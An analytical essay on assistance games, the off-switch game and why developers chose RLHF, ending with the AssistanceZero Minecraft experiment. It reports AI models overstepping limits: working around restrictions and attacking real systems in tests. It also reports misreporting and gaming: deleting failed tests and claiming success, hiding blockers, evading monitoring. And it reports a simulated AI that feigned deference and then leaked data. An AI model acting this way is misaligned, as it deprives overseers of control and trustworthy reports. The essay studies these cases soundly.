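The original game also assumed that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant obtains code to do it. Only the person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

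| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. The overall average is 1. But the pair can average 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which also lets the person infer from a request that the code is the newer version.

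Even when the person is perfectly rational and the assistant shares their goal, the best plan can have the assistant bypass them half the time. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, and so can limiting communication between them.

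A chatbot can usually say what it has found. If the assistant in the example reports which version the code is for, the person can approve the two combinations that work and refuse the other two. The average rises to 2, and the assistant never has to act without permission. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that the person can make every decision if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. An assistant that asks permission without mentioning an important problem is therefore deferring in a much weaker sense.

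### The reasons developers give

When Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in 2021, they also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", which they compared to corrigibility. For this comparison they cited Soares and colleagues, who had tried to make a machine indifferent to being switched off, rather than the off-switch game. The citation is a slight clue about where the idea came from, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had presented the off-switch game as an alternative to that earlier work, in which deference would follow from the robot's doubts about its goal.

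In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the present stage of development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist shutdown. Anthropic argues that because training is imperfect, a model could have bad values or mistaken views without realising it. It therefore wants Claude's commitment to oversight to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

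OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has a similar rule. The assistant should pursue only goals that follow from the instructions it operates under, and it must not adopt goals such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. OpenAI is concerned both that an assistant might misunderstand a task and that training might have given it the wrong objectives. Its rules on clarifying questions mostly address misunderstanding, while the ban on evading shutdown also protects against wrong objectives.

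In the off-switch game, the model is uncertain about what people want, whereas in these documents the developers are uncertain about the model's values and judgment. The model's own confidence does little to reduce their uncertainty. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that training has left a model with bad values, and the model is 99% sure that people are wrong to stop it. If a model with bad values would be just as sure, by Bayes' rule this confidence leaves the 5% unchanged. Suppose also that resisting gains 1 if the model's values are good and loses 100 if they are bad. Resisting would then yield 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on average, so the developers want a model that accepts being stopped no matter how sure it is.

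A model could make the same calculation about itself, which would bring the two reasons closer together. It would have to take seriously the possibility that its reward formula or its way of learning was wrong. Carey argued that a machine made safe this way would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning exactly over so many possibilities is intractable. Anthropic tells Claude why oversight matters and hopes that Claude agrees, but doesn't want Claude's behaviour to depend on that agreement. This approach is closer to Carey's hard-coded shutdown than to the robot in the off-switch game, except that training makes obedience likely, not guaranteed.

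The two reasons lead to different predictions about a model that people are trying to stop or correct:

| Situation | Off-switch game | Developers' guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The model is 60% sure it is right, and the person errs 5% of the time | Defers | Defers |
| The model is 99% sure, with the same person | Carries on | May object, but defers |
| The person turns out to be less reliable | Defers less | Still defers |
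| The model could learn more by avoiding shutdown | May avoid it | Accepts shutdown |
| Developers find good evidence that the model's values are sound | No direct effect | Developers may allow it more independence |

To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher could have people with different track records give a model the same order to stop, and vary how much evidence the model has that the order is a mistake. If the model stopped deferring once it was more reliable than the person, that would fit the assistance game, while constant deference would fit the guidelines. The incidents and tests that developers reported in 2026 don't provide this comparison, but they include several cases where models failed to defer.

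### Failures to stop and failures to report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It also submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

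A player in an assistance game would treat a restriction as evidence about what people want. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that people would object to an action. Suppose also that people restrict 80% of the actions they object to and 10% of the others. A restriction then raises the chance that people would object from 20% to about 67%, which gives the assistant good reason to ask, or to stop if nobody is available. Claude did not defer as its developer wanted. Its workarounds look more like the behaviour of a system that treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing a task, but they could also come from a player whose user model was badly wrong, for example one that took most restrictions to be accidental.

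An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 provides a more direct test, because researchers changed what a model believed. In the cybersecurity exercises it covers, Claude models reached real systems while their instructions described a simulation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

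In the off-switch game, a higher chance of harm lowers the expected value of acting and makes stopping or consulting someone more attractive. Here the model's stated belief shifted towards harm being more likely, but its behaviour did not change accordingly. This is only modest evidence against the idea that uncertainty controls Claude's deference, because the model may still have thought that real harm was unlikely, and it was uncertain about where it was rather than about what anybody wanted. In some of the incidents, the models did try to stop the task. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack.

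Anthropic's constitution also advises Claude that when it suspects a test, it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Claude Mythos 5 did not follow that advice in the exercises, so the incident also shows the limits of written guidelines.

Models sometimes express deference to a decision and then act against it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which a model played Atlas, an AI working for a fictional company. Atlas raised a concern with the chief executive, who reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas replied, "I respect that the call is yours to make." It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

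Atlas appeared to act as it did because it thought disclosure was the ethical choice. A machine in the off-switch game would also have no reason to wait if it were nearly certain that the person was wrong, so the theory does not rule out this kind of behaviour. But the game assumes that the machine shares the goal of the person it defers to, whereas Atlas knew what the chief executive wanted and acted on its own view of what was right. Anthropic has collected other simulated cases in which models went against a user's instructions because of their own motivations, such as protecting another model. More uncertainty about the user's wishes would not prevent these failures, because the model already knows what the user has asked for.

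The same problem occurs in real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Some agents quietly disabled tests after reasoning that they should not.

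OpenAI found a related weakness in its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

In an assistance game, an assistant has little reason to keep a known obstacle from the user. Garber and colleagues showed that when two players share a reward and both play as well as they can, more communication never lowers their expected reward. If the assistant reports a missing file, for example, the user can supply it, change the task or reject the result. Otherwise, the user may approve work they would have turned down had they known.

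Training on ratings of single replies could cause such omissions, because a rater who can't see that a file was missing may prefer a report that mentions no problems. OpenAI hasn't shown that this is the cause, but it has reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can therefore report obstacles, and whether they do depends partly on their developer's instructions, as the explanation based on guidelines would predict.

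Deference can also vary widely between models. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their permitted limits on difficult or impossible tasks. Without safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded those limits in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is much better at understanding both what users intend and how a model should behave. Better inference about users would fit an assistance game, and better knowledge of the rules would fit an explanation based on guidelines, but the test result doesn't distinguish between them.

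Developers also use safeguards that don't depend on the model to stop itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This off switch works regardless of the model's estimate of what people want, which is the kind of protection Carey recommended, though it can stop only what the classifier recognises.

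Much of this evidence comes from tests, which may exaggerate how often deployed assistants fail to defer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made worse decisions in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its performance substantially if the description was correct and worsened it substantially if the description was wrong. The models were apparently adjusting their behaviour to a guess about what somebody wanted, much as the assistant in an assistance game would. But they may have been guessing what the tester wanted rather than what the user wanted.

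## Why developers did not train assistants by solving assistance games

To build an assistant that asks and defers because it is unsure what people want, developers could write down an assistance game and train the assistant to play it well. OpenAI and Anthropic instead trained their chatbots on example conversations and ratings. The clearest documented reasons come from researchers who knew the theory and chose to work on something else, chiefly Jan Leike's group in 2018 and Rohin Shah, who had helped develop the theory. Some practical reasons people might add, such as users' impatience with questions, rest more on inference.

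### Planning for every goal at once

An assistant that knows its user's goal can plan a single sequence of actions, but one that is uncertain about the goal needs a plan that branches, because whatever the user does next will change what it believes. Suppose an assistant and a user are cooking together, and on each turn each of them can add one of two ingredients or do nothing. A plan for the assistant's next three moves must specify the first move, a second move for each of the three things the user might do, and a third move for each of the nine ways the user's first two turns might go. That is 13 choices with three options each, so there are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, possible plans. Planning a fourth move raises the number to 3⁴⁰, or roughly 10¹⁹.

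In this count, the user is a fixed part of the environment. If the user can choose a policy too, the imaginary coordinator from the 2016 paper has to decide what the user would do under every possible goal. With n user actions, m assistant actions and N possible values of θ, the coordinator has nᴺ × m options on each turn. In the kitchen, it has 27 options for two recipes and 2,187 for six.

Most of this work turns out to be unnecessary. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person already knows θ. When the computer evaluates a plan for the assistant, it also knows how the assistant will respond to anything the person does. For each recipe, it can therefore work out the person's best action directly, without listing all the rules the person might follow. The value of an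 assistant plan σ is then

V(σ, s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a, a_assistant) · V(σ_a, s′, θ),

where a is the person's action, a_assistant is the plan's first move, and σ_a is the rest of the plan once the person has done a. The number of options per turn falls from nᴺ × m to m, and the solution is still optimal.

With two recipes, the standard method solved the game in 4.4 seconds and the new one in 0.07 seconds. With three, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in a third of a second.

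These were still tiny games. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues used approximate search, and one game they solved had about 10 billion states. Making the right dish gave a reward of 1, but with four recipes and four ingredients, their search averaged only 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the standard search. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistance games that researchers had solved before 2025 had fewer than 20 possible goals and were typically set in small grid worlds, where the goal might be to collect lemons.

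A chat allows far more possible actions than a kitchen task. Even the improved calculation has to consider every action the user might take, and in a chat, each possible message is an action. If a chatbot's vocabulary has 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of ten pieces.

That rules out exact solutions, but nobody solves Go exactly either, and RLHF only approximately solves its own optimisation problem. By 2020, researchers including Shah had applied deep reinforcement learning to small assistance games. The difficulty of planning explains why a laboratory choosing a training method in 2019 or 2022 had no large working example to copy, but not why the laboratories with the most computing power didn't try to produce one.

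### Who writes the prior

Leike and colleagues objected that CIRL moves the specification problem without removing it. A developer has to write down a prior over reward functions instead of a single reward function, and the assistant's performance depends on how good that prior is.

Suppose 30% of people who type "clean this up" want duplicate rows removed and the rest want the formatting tidied, but the developer's prior gives the first reading a probability of 3%. The assistant scores 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, users can't correct mistakes, and the penalty for asking is 0.1. The assistant calculates that asking would gain 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, which is less than the penalty, so it follows the theory and tidies the formatting without asking. It averages 0.4, when asking would have yielded 0.9.

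The objection is strongest against a prior written by hand. A developer could instead estimate one from records of what users wanted, and Leike and colleagues' own plan assumed that a system can learn people's intentions from data accurately enough. Their plan also depends on something like a prior. They note that a reward model can't be trained on all possible outcomes, so it has to generalise, and how it generalises depends partly on the design of the network. A developer who never writes down a prior therefore still influences how a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons scores outcomes that no rater saw.

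Leike and colleagues also doubted that anyone could use the optimal solution of the game. It consists of a policy for the assistant and a matching policy for the user, and developers can't tell users exactly how to behave. In an efficient solution, the user might first transmit θ in an agreed code, and both players would then optimise a known reward. But a user who could specify their own θ could give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and wouldn't need the game. People usually aren't aware of all their preferences, which is much of what makes alignment difficult.

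The point about prescribing behaviour has an answer, because an assistant that plans around a realistic user model doesn't need its users to follow instructions. Fern and colleagues had already treated the user as part of the environment in 2014. The point about self-knowledge is harder to answer, because the standard definition assumes the user knows θ from the start. The problem matters more for a question like whether to change careers than for cleaning up a spreadsheet, where people mostly know what they want once they see the options.

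### When people do not behave as the model assumes

An assistant that plans around a user model inherits the model's mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues say researchers dismissed assistance games in complex settings for two reasons, the difficulty of planning and the need for a user model. RLHF makes a simpler assumption about how raters choose between two replies, and it never has to predict what a user will say next.

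Malik and colleagues measured how much the assumption matters. In the best pair of policies for their kitchen, the person acts to show the robot which dish they want. Someone who wants soup adds tomatoes first, because the sandwich has none. Someone who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, and the robot treats the pause as a request for a sandwich, so a real cook who was only hesitating would also get one.

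With four recipes, the robot and a simulated person who taught in this way made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when the person sometimes chose badly. When the person acted efficiently but didn't teach, success fell to about 70%. When the person neither taught nor acted fully rationally, it fell to about 40%, compared with 25% for picking a recipe at random. A pilot study that the researchers called very preliminary suggested that real people teach robots to some extent.

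The same sensitivity would affect a chatbot. A common way to model imperfect people, which Malik and colleagues also used, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is how good the action is for the person and β is how reliably they pick good actions. Suppose an assistant believes with probability 0.7 that the user wants formatting and 0.3 that they want rows removed. It tidies a sample of the spreadsheet, and the user says nothing. Assume that a user who wanted formatting would certainly stay silent, and that for a user who wanted rows removed, Q is 1 higher for complaining than for silence. If β is 5, the second kind of user would stay silent less than 1% of the time, so the probability that the user wants rows removed drops to 0.3%. If β is 0.5, they would stay silent 38% of the time, and the probability drops only to 14%. If a mistake can't be corrected and checking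 with the user carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should go ahead when β is 5 and check when β is 0.5. Its choice therefore depends on the value of β, and a high value would be wrong for the many people who don't bother to complain.

Estimating β from behaviour is hard because the same behaviour can fit different combinations of goals and habits. A person who always picks the best action for some reward R behaves exactly like a person who always picks the worst action for −R. Leike and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that inverse reinforcement learning is impossible when the system can assume nothing about how rational people are. Developers can rule out perverse cases with common sense, but ordinary ambiguities remain, such as whether a user is satisfied or just tired of arguing.

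### What training can specify

Rohin Shah has called assistance games "math poetry about what we want", comparing them with coherent extrapolated volition, which Shah called poetry in English. Coherent extrapolated volition is an older proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. Neither proposal explains how to build a capable system.

Shah's main stated reason for not working on algorithms for assistance games was that they rely on explicit probability distributions over reward functions with many dimensions, and researchers lack good techniques for working with these distributions. Shah expected deep learning to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) before such techniques arrived. If capable AI had looked likely to come from explicit planning or search, Shah would have been excited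 to push the approach forward.

Deep learning also raises a problem that better techniques for handling distributions wouldn't fix. As Shah describes it, training searches for a program that scores well on the training examples, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To get the safety properties of an assistance game, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn more by observing them. But training constrains only how the program behaves on the training inputs, and of the many programs that would behave the same way on them, only some reason like a player in an assistance game. For example, a program that estimates its chance of guessing wrong and one that asks for clarification whenever a request contains the word "clean" could pass the same tests, then behave differently with a new user.

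This is a good reason to doubt that training on an assistance game would guarantee a safe machine, but a weaker reason to choose RLHF, which does not control the learned program's reasoning either. A company that only wanted a chatbot to ask questions at better times could be satisfied with that behaviour regardless of the reasoning behind it.

Shah's view came up in an online argument when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. One writer wrote that people now widely saw Russell's programme as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and cited Shah and another alignment researcher, Alex Turner. A critic objected that the linked sources didn't support this. The critic added that in 2016, building helpful chatbots from language models would also have required a shift in how the field did AI, yet nobody would conclude from this that language modelling was irrelevant to deep learning.

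Shah then rejected the description too. Shah wrote that assistance games are about what an AI system should do and deep learning is about how to make a system do it, so a developer can use deep learning to solve an assistance game. Shah thought the question of how was more pressing and had moved to working on it. Shah also described chatbots as "very assistance-flavored", which counts as a successful prediction, but thought it unlikely that the Berkeley group's work on CIRL had done much to cause this. When asked, Turner did call assistance games mostly irrelevant, with moderate confidence.

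A developer could optimise a neural network against a hidden goal and a simulated user. But when developers were settling on RLHF, the theory of assistance games gave them little help with their most immediate problem, which was getting a large network to behave well at all.

### Cheap ratings, good guesses and impatient users

Developers could start work on RLHF immediately. Leike and colleagues called their programme "shovel-ready" and wanted an economical method, so that nobody would be tempted to build unaligned agents to save money. The method could use standard reinforcement learning, and whenever someone invented a better agent, developers could use it in the same set-up. People didn't have to demonstrate a task or judge every step of it.

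RLHF took even less work for chatbots, because raters compare single replies and nobody has to play a user who responds. Raters can do this because a chatbot's reply is long and meaningful enough to judge on its own. In Minecraft, they would have to judge whether an assistant should step left or step up. Laidlaw and colleagues left RLHF out of their experiment partly because they couldn't see how anyone would make that judgement.

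Training an assistant by solving an assistance game requires whole conversations, with someone playing the user in each. Before language models could do this convincingly, developers would have had to pay people to talk to every new version of the assistant during training. They would also have needed more conversations to teach the assistant the same thing, because a single score at the end doesn't show which of its messages helped. This method would therefore have cost more than RLHF, and Leike and colleagues wrote that they wanted an economical method, which shows that cost mattered to people who shaped RLHF. It is still an inference that OpenAI or anyone else compared the two methods and chose the cheaper one.

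A more speculative but plausible explanation is that pretrained models already guessed what users meant often enough. Leike and colleagues observed in 2018 that existing prose and video contain a lot of information about human intentions, and a network that has learned to predict such prose has absorbed some of it. Chatbot users can also say what they want. In the kitchen experiments, Malik and colleagues assumed that the person could not explain the recipe, so the robot had to infer it from the person's actions and pauses. In an example from Leike and colleagues, someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence instead of making it at that time for several days while a robot watches.

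The figures from InstructGPT roughly indicate how little there was to gain. OpenAI's contractors marked 7.9% of the prompts for ranking as ambiguous. Suppose the likelier reading of each has a probability of 0.7. If users can't correct mistakes and the penalty for asking is 0.1, asking improves the result by 0.5 on those prompts, or about 0.04 on average across all prompts. If users can repair a mistake at a loss of 0.2, asking isn't worthwhile on any of them. A developer looking for improvements in 2022 would have found larger ones elsewhere, such as getting the model to stop inventing facts. But this is a reconstruction of what developers might have seen, and contractors may have missed ambiguities that users would have noticed.

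Developers may have avoided assistance games because questions annoy users, but this is also conjecture. OpenAI does care about the burden of questions, as shown by its rules against trivial ones and its advertising of a model that needs less back and forth. But an assistance game already includes that burden as the penalty for asking. Because of the annoyance, a developer could reasonably expect little benefit from solving the game, or fear that an assistant trained with an imperfect solution would ask too many questions, but neither concern counts against the theory.

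### The supporters' reply

Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, think researchers dismissed assistance games too early because of "seemingly insurmountable challenges". They meant their Minecraft assistant, which faced more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, to show that large games are tractable. They also argue that RLHF has faults that more or better ratings won't necessarily remove.

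Their most serious charge is that RLHF rewards deception. Suppose a coding assistant can't get a program to work. Raters score an honest report of failure 0.3. They score a false report of success 1 if they believe it and 0 if they catch it. If they catch 40% of false reports, lying scores 0.6 on average, so training pushes the assistant towards lying. In an assistance game whose reward is the number of hidden tests the program passes, lying gains nothing, and an honest report may lead the user to supply whatever was missing. The assistant also has a reason to look for bugs the user would never notice.

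This works because the developer wrote the tests or the task description, and so knows the goal during training. A real user's θ isn't written down anywhere, so a company that trained on real conversations would have to infer success from what users said or did, and an assistant could again gain by misleading them. In the version Laidlaw and colleagues propose for chatbots, a language model reads a description of the simulated user's task and judges the finished conversation. They say this would leave "less incentive for deception". Some incentive could remain, since an assistant might learn to fool the judge.

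Their other complaint, that RLHF discourages the assistant from asking questions, is weaker because developers can fix at least part of that problem without an assistance game. Anthropic says it does this with Claude.

Supporters sometimes state the case for the framework more strongly than the results allow. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's award citation for Russell, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), described the key result as being that "assistance game solvers are provably beneficial". Such proofs assume that the solver has the right prior and the right model of people. A kitchen robot's success rate fell from over 90% to 40% when the cook did not match its model. Russell was more cautious in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), saying that people will be happy with the result "under certain assumptions". He also said that nobody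 could yet tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game solver, which was "still some distance away", and that researchers still had to understand how irrationally real people play.

Russell explains the companies' choice as a wrong turn. In the same talk he imagined an aviation industry that bred larger and larger birds to carry passengers. The birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, so nobody could certify them as safe. He thinks language models have a similar fault, because developers train them to imitate people. People have goals, so a model that imitates them well is likely to acquire goals too and pursue them for itself, as when a chatbot tries to persuade a user to marry it.

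Russell has kept up this criticism. On The AI in Business Podcast's *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), he presented his group's Minecraft assistant as fundamentally different from current methods. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (December 2025) reported that he doubted chatbots would lead to AGI and quoted him as saying that they might have reached "pretty much the plateau". Chatbots have improved a great deal since, so that forecast has not held up well. Finviz's *AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human Being'* reported that he called AI systems "human imitators" around the time of the India AI Impact Summit in 2026.

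In February 2026 Stuart Russell gave an economic reason for the lack of alternatives. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, he thinks investors find it easiest to bet on making existing systems bigger because the technology industry is good at that. He also criticised chatbots for making confident claims without real understanding and for flattering their users, and he considers the flattery a major contributor to some users' delusions. An assistant in a well-specified assistance game would have no reason to flatter anyone who didn't want it, whereas raters who enjoy praise may reward a chatbot for flattery.

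When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it deceptive and otherwise misaligned, Russell told The Information, "I think it's about time," in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the interview, he called perfect alignment unattainable and blamed what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. He argued that this works in a laboratory where a robot can do little more than drive to the lift, but fails once a powerful system acts in the real world, because nobody can state the objective completely and correctly.

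Russell's criticisms apply to different stages of training. His 2024 statement that language models are imitators and do not optimise a fixed objective describes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. His complaint about fixed objectives applies to reinforcement learning against a finished reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal for chatbots would replace only this later stage. It would still begin with a network pretrained on human text, so if imitation gives models goals of their own, the assistant would start with them too.

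### Which reasons still apply

From 2016 until the Minecraft result in 2025, developers had good reason for caution because no one had solved a large assistance game. The expense of finding someone to play the user was mainly a problem from 2016 to 2022, since a language model can now play that role. Developers already train coding agents on whether a whole task succeeds, so rating single replies is less of a shortcut than it was.

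Leike and colleagues' objection about the prior has weakened for a similar reason. A developer can now ask a language model for thousands of plausible tasks and use them as the possible values of θ. But the developer still decides what the tasks cover, and the theory's guarantees don't cover a goal that never appears in training. Their observation that people don't fully know their own preferences applies as much as it did in 2018.

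User models remain a serious obstacle. Early assistance games modeled people as too rational, and simulated users can now be too helpful, like the ordinary simulated operator in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks. An assistant trained with such a user would learn that wrong guesses are easy to correct, and would ask real people too few questions.

Shah's doubts still apply. The Minecraft assistant learned an explicit distribution over an enormous number of goals, but a house divides neatly into blocks, and the assistant could predict each block separately. Nobody has shown how to divide what a person wants in the same way. Better training games also would not determine what kind of program training produces.

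If developers did conclude that good guesses made questions unnecessary, that reasoning suited the chatbots of 2022 better than the agents of 2026. A user can usually correct a chatbot's wrong guess with another message, but an agent that guesses wrong while working on a user's files may delete something the user can't get back.

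## The Minecraft experiment that solved a large assistance game

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant to help people build houses whose plans it can't see. Its assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. AssistanceZero, the algorithm they developed for it, is the best evidence so far that developers can solve large assistance games in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that assistance games would produce better chatbots than RLHF does.

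### A house the assistant cannot see

A person and an assistant share a world of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing one of ten block types, including air. On each turn, a player can wait, move a step, break a block or place one. The person sees the goal as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's actions but not the blueprint, and neither player can send messages.

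The blueprint is θ. Ten block types in just 400 positions would give 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations, but real houses have floors, walls and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues took their blueprints from a dataset of houses that people had built in Minecraft and held some back for testing.

The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current blocks into the blueprint. Each turn pays both players

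R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

so a correct placement or removal earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Nothing in this formula counts the person's effort. The assistant saves the person work only because two builders can approach the blueprint faster than one.

Mistakes are also easy to repair. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a wrong block that someone removes ten steps later subtracts only about 0.4 in total. Suppose the assistant is 30% sure that a block belongs somewhere. Placing it loses 0.4 on average if mistakes are permanent, but gains about 0.02 if someone always removes a wrong block ten steps later, ignoring the turn spent removing it. The same arithmetic favoured tidying the spreadsheet without asking when the user could correct a mistake.

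### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a user model, which turned the game into a POMDP, and then tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI also used to train InstructGPT. PPO tries actions and makes those that lead to more reward more likely. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. When it couldn't, it contributed 0% of the house, and the simulated person needed about as many actions as when building alone.

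The researchers think the reward was too noisy. The assistant shares its reward with the person, so its score can rise when the person does something useful, even if the assistant does something foolish. The assistant can also lose a point for a sensible guess about the hidden blueprint that turns out wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do very little of either.

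Some changes helped slightly. Removing the network's memory raised the assistant's contribution to 2%, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions raised the contribution to 4%, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block raised it to 7%. But an assistant rewarded only for its own actions is no longer playing an assistance game. The researchers warned that it might learn to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

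In the best set-up, training the PPO network to also predict the blueprint lowered the assistant's contribution from 7% to 3%. The assistant apparently needed a way to use its predictions when choosing what to do.

### Predicting the goal and planning with the prediction

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many continuations, which it can do because it is given the rules, including how to tell who has won. An assistant that isn't given θ can't simulate the future as directly, because it can't calculate what the person will do next or how much reward its actions will earn.

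AssistanceZero learns to predict both. One neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the goal, as a probability for each block type at each position;
- the person's next action, as a probability for each possible action;
- the value, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- the policy, which suggests actions that are worth considering.

A tree search then uses these outputs to plan. At each history h it selects the assistant action a with the highest value of

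Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)),

where Q is the average result of that action in the simulations so far, π is the network's policy, N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c sets how much the search explores. The formula favours actions that have worked well and promising ones that the search has hardly tried. The search then draws a reply from the predicted actions of the person, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goal. When it reaches a history it has not seen before, it adds the network's value estimate and updates the averages for the actions that led there. During training, it did this 100 times before each action.

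For example, suppose the network gives a 60% chance that the blueprint requires a patch of earth to be dug out. Digging now earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the search simulates the person digging next to the patch, the network may raise the probability to 90%, and digging would then earn 0.8 on average. The search can therefore account for how the person's actions will change the assistant's belief. In principle, this includes the value of information, though 100 simulations can cover only a tiny part of what might happen.

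After each round of play, the researchers trained the policy to imitate the search's choices, and trained the other three outputs to match what had happened, including the true blueprint. They also penalised goal predictions that moved too far from those made during play, because the network tended to overfit to recent houses. In a smaller test, removing this penalty lowered the assistant's contribution from 25% to 18%. Removing the network's memory lowered it to about zero, as expected in a game where evidence about θ builds up over time. The assistant practised for about 8 million steps in total.

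The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house when paired with a simulated person that imitated human players. With its help, the simulated person made 158 placements and removals instead of 200, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

The assistant did equally well when the researchers turned the search off after training and let the policy output choose every action. The network had learned to reproduce the results of planning without searching. Even an assistant trained by solving an assistance game may therefore do no explicit planning when people use it. This makes it harder to tell from a chatbot's behaviour whether it calculates the value of a question or has learned when to ask.

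### Simulating people from 18 recorded episodes

To make its user models resemble real people, the team recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. The participants built alone in half of the episodes and with help from an experienced player in the other half. The researchers compared eight user models of three kinds.

Two models were trained by reinforcement learning, without human data, to build houses as well as possible. Three learned only to imitate the recordings. The other three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning. Its tree search starts from the actions a person would probably take and shifts towards those that bring the house closer to the blueprint. The table shows the model of each kind that predicted best. The first column is a geometric average calculated from the researchers' prediction scores for people building alone.

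| User model | Probability given to a person's actual next action | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning | 14% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The model trained only by reinforcement learning built better than people do and predicted their actions very poorly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built slowly, probably because small errors accumulated and led it into situations that the recordings didn't cover. Adding planning to the imitation model mostly fixed the slow building, with little loss of predictive accuracy.

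The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the pure reinforcement learning models did worst. Malik and colleagues' kitchen robot had shown the same weakness, failing more often when the cook was less rational than it assumed. The Minecraft experiment shows that a small amount of human data can correct much of this weakness, at least in a game where everyone is trying to copy a blueprint.

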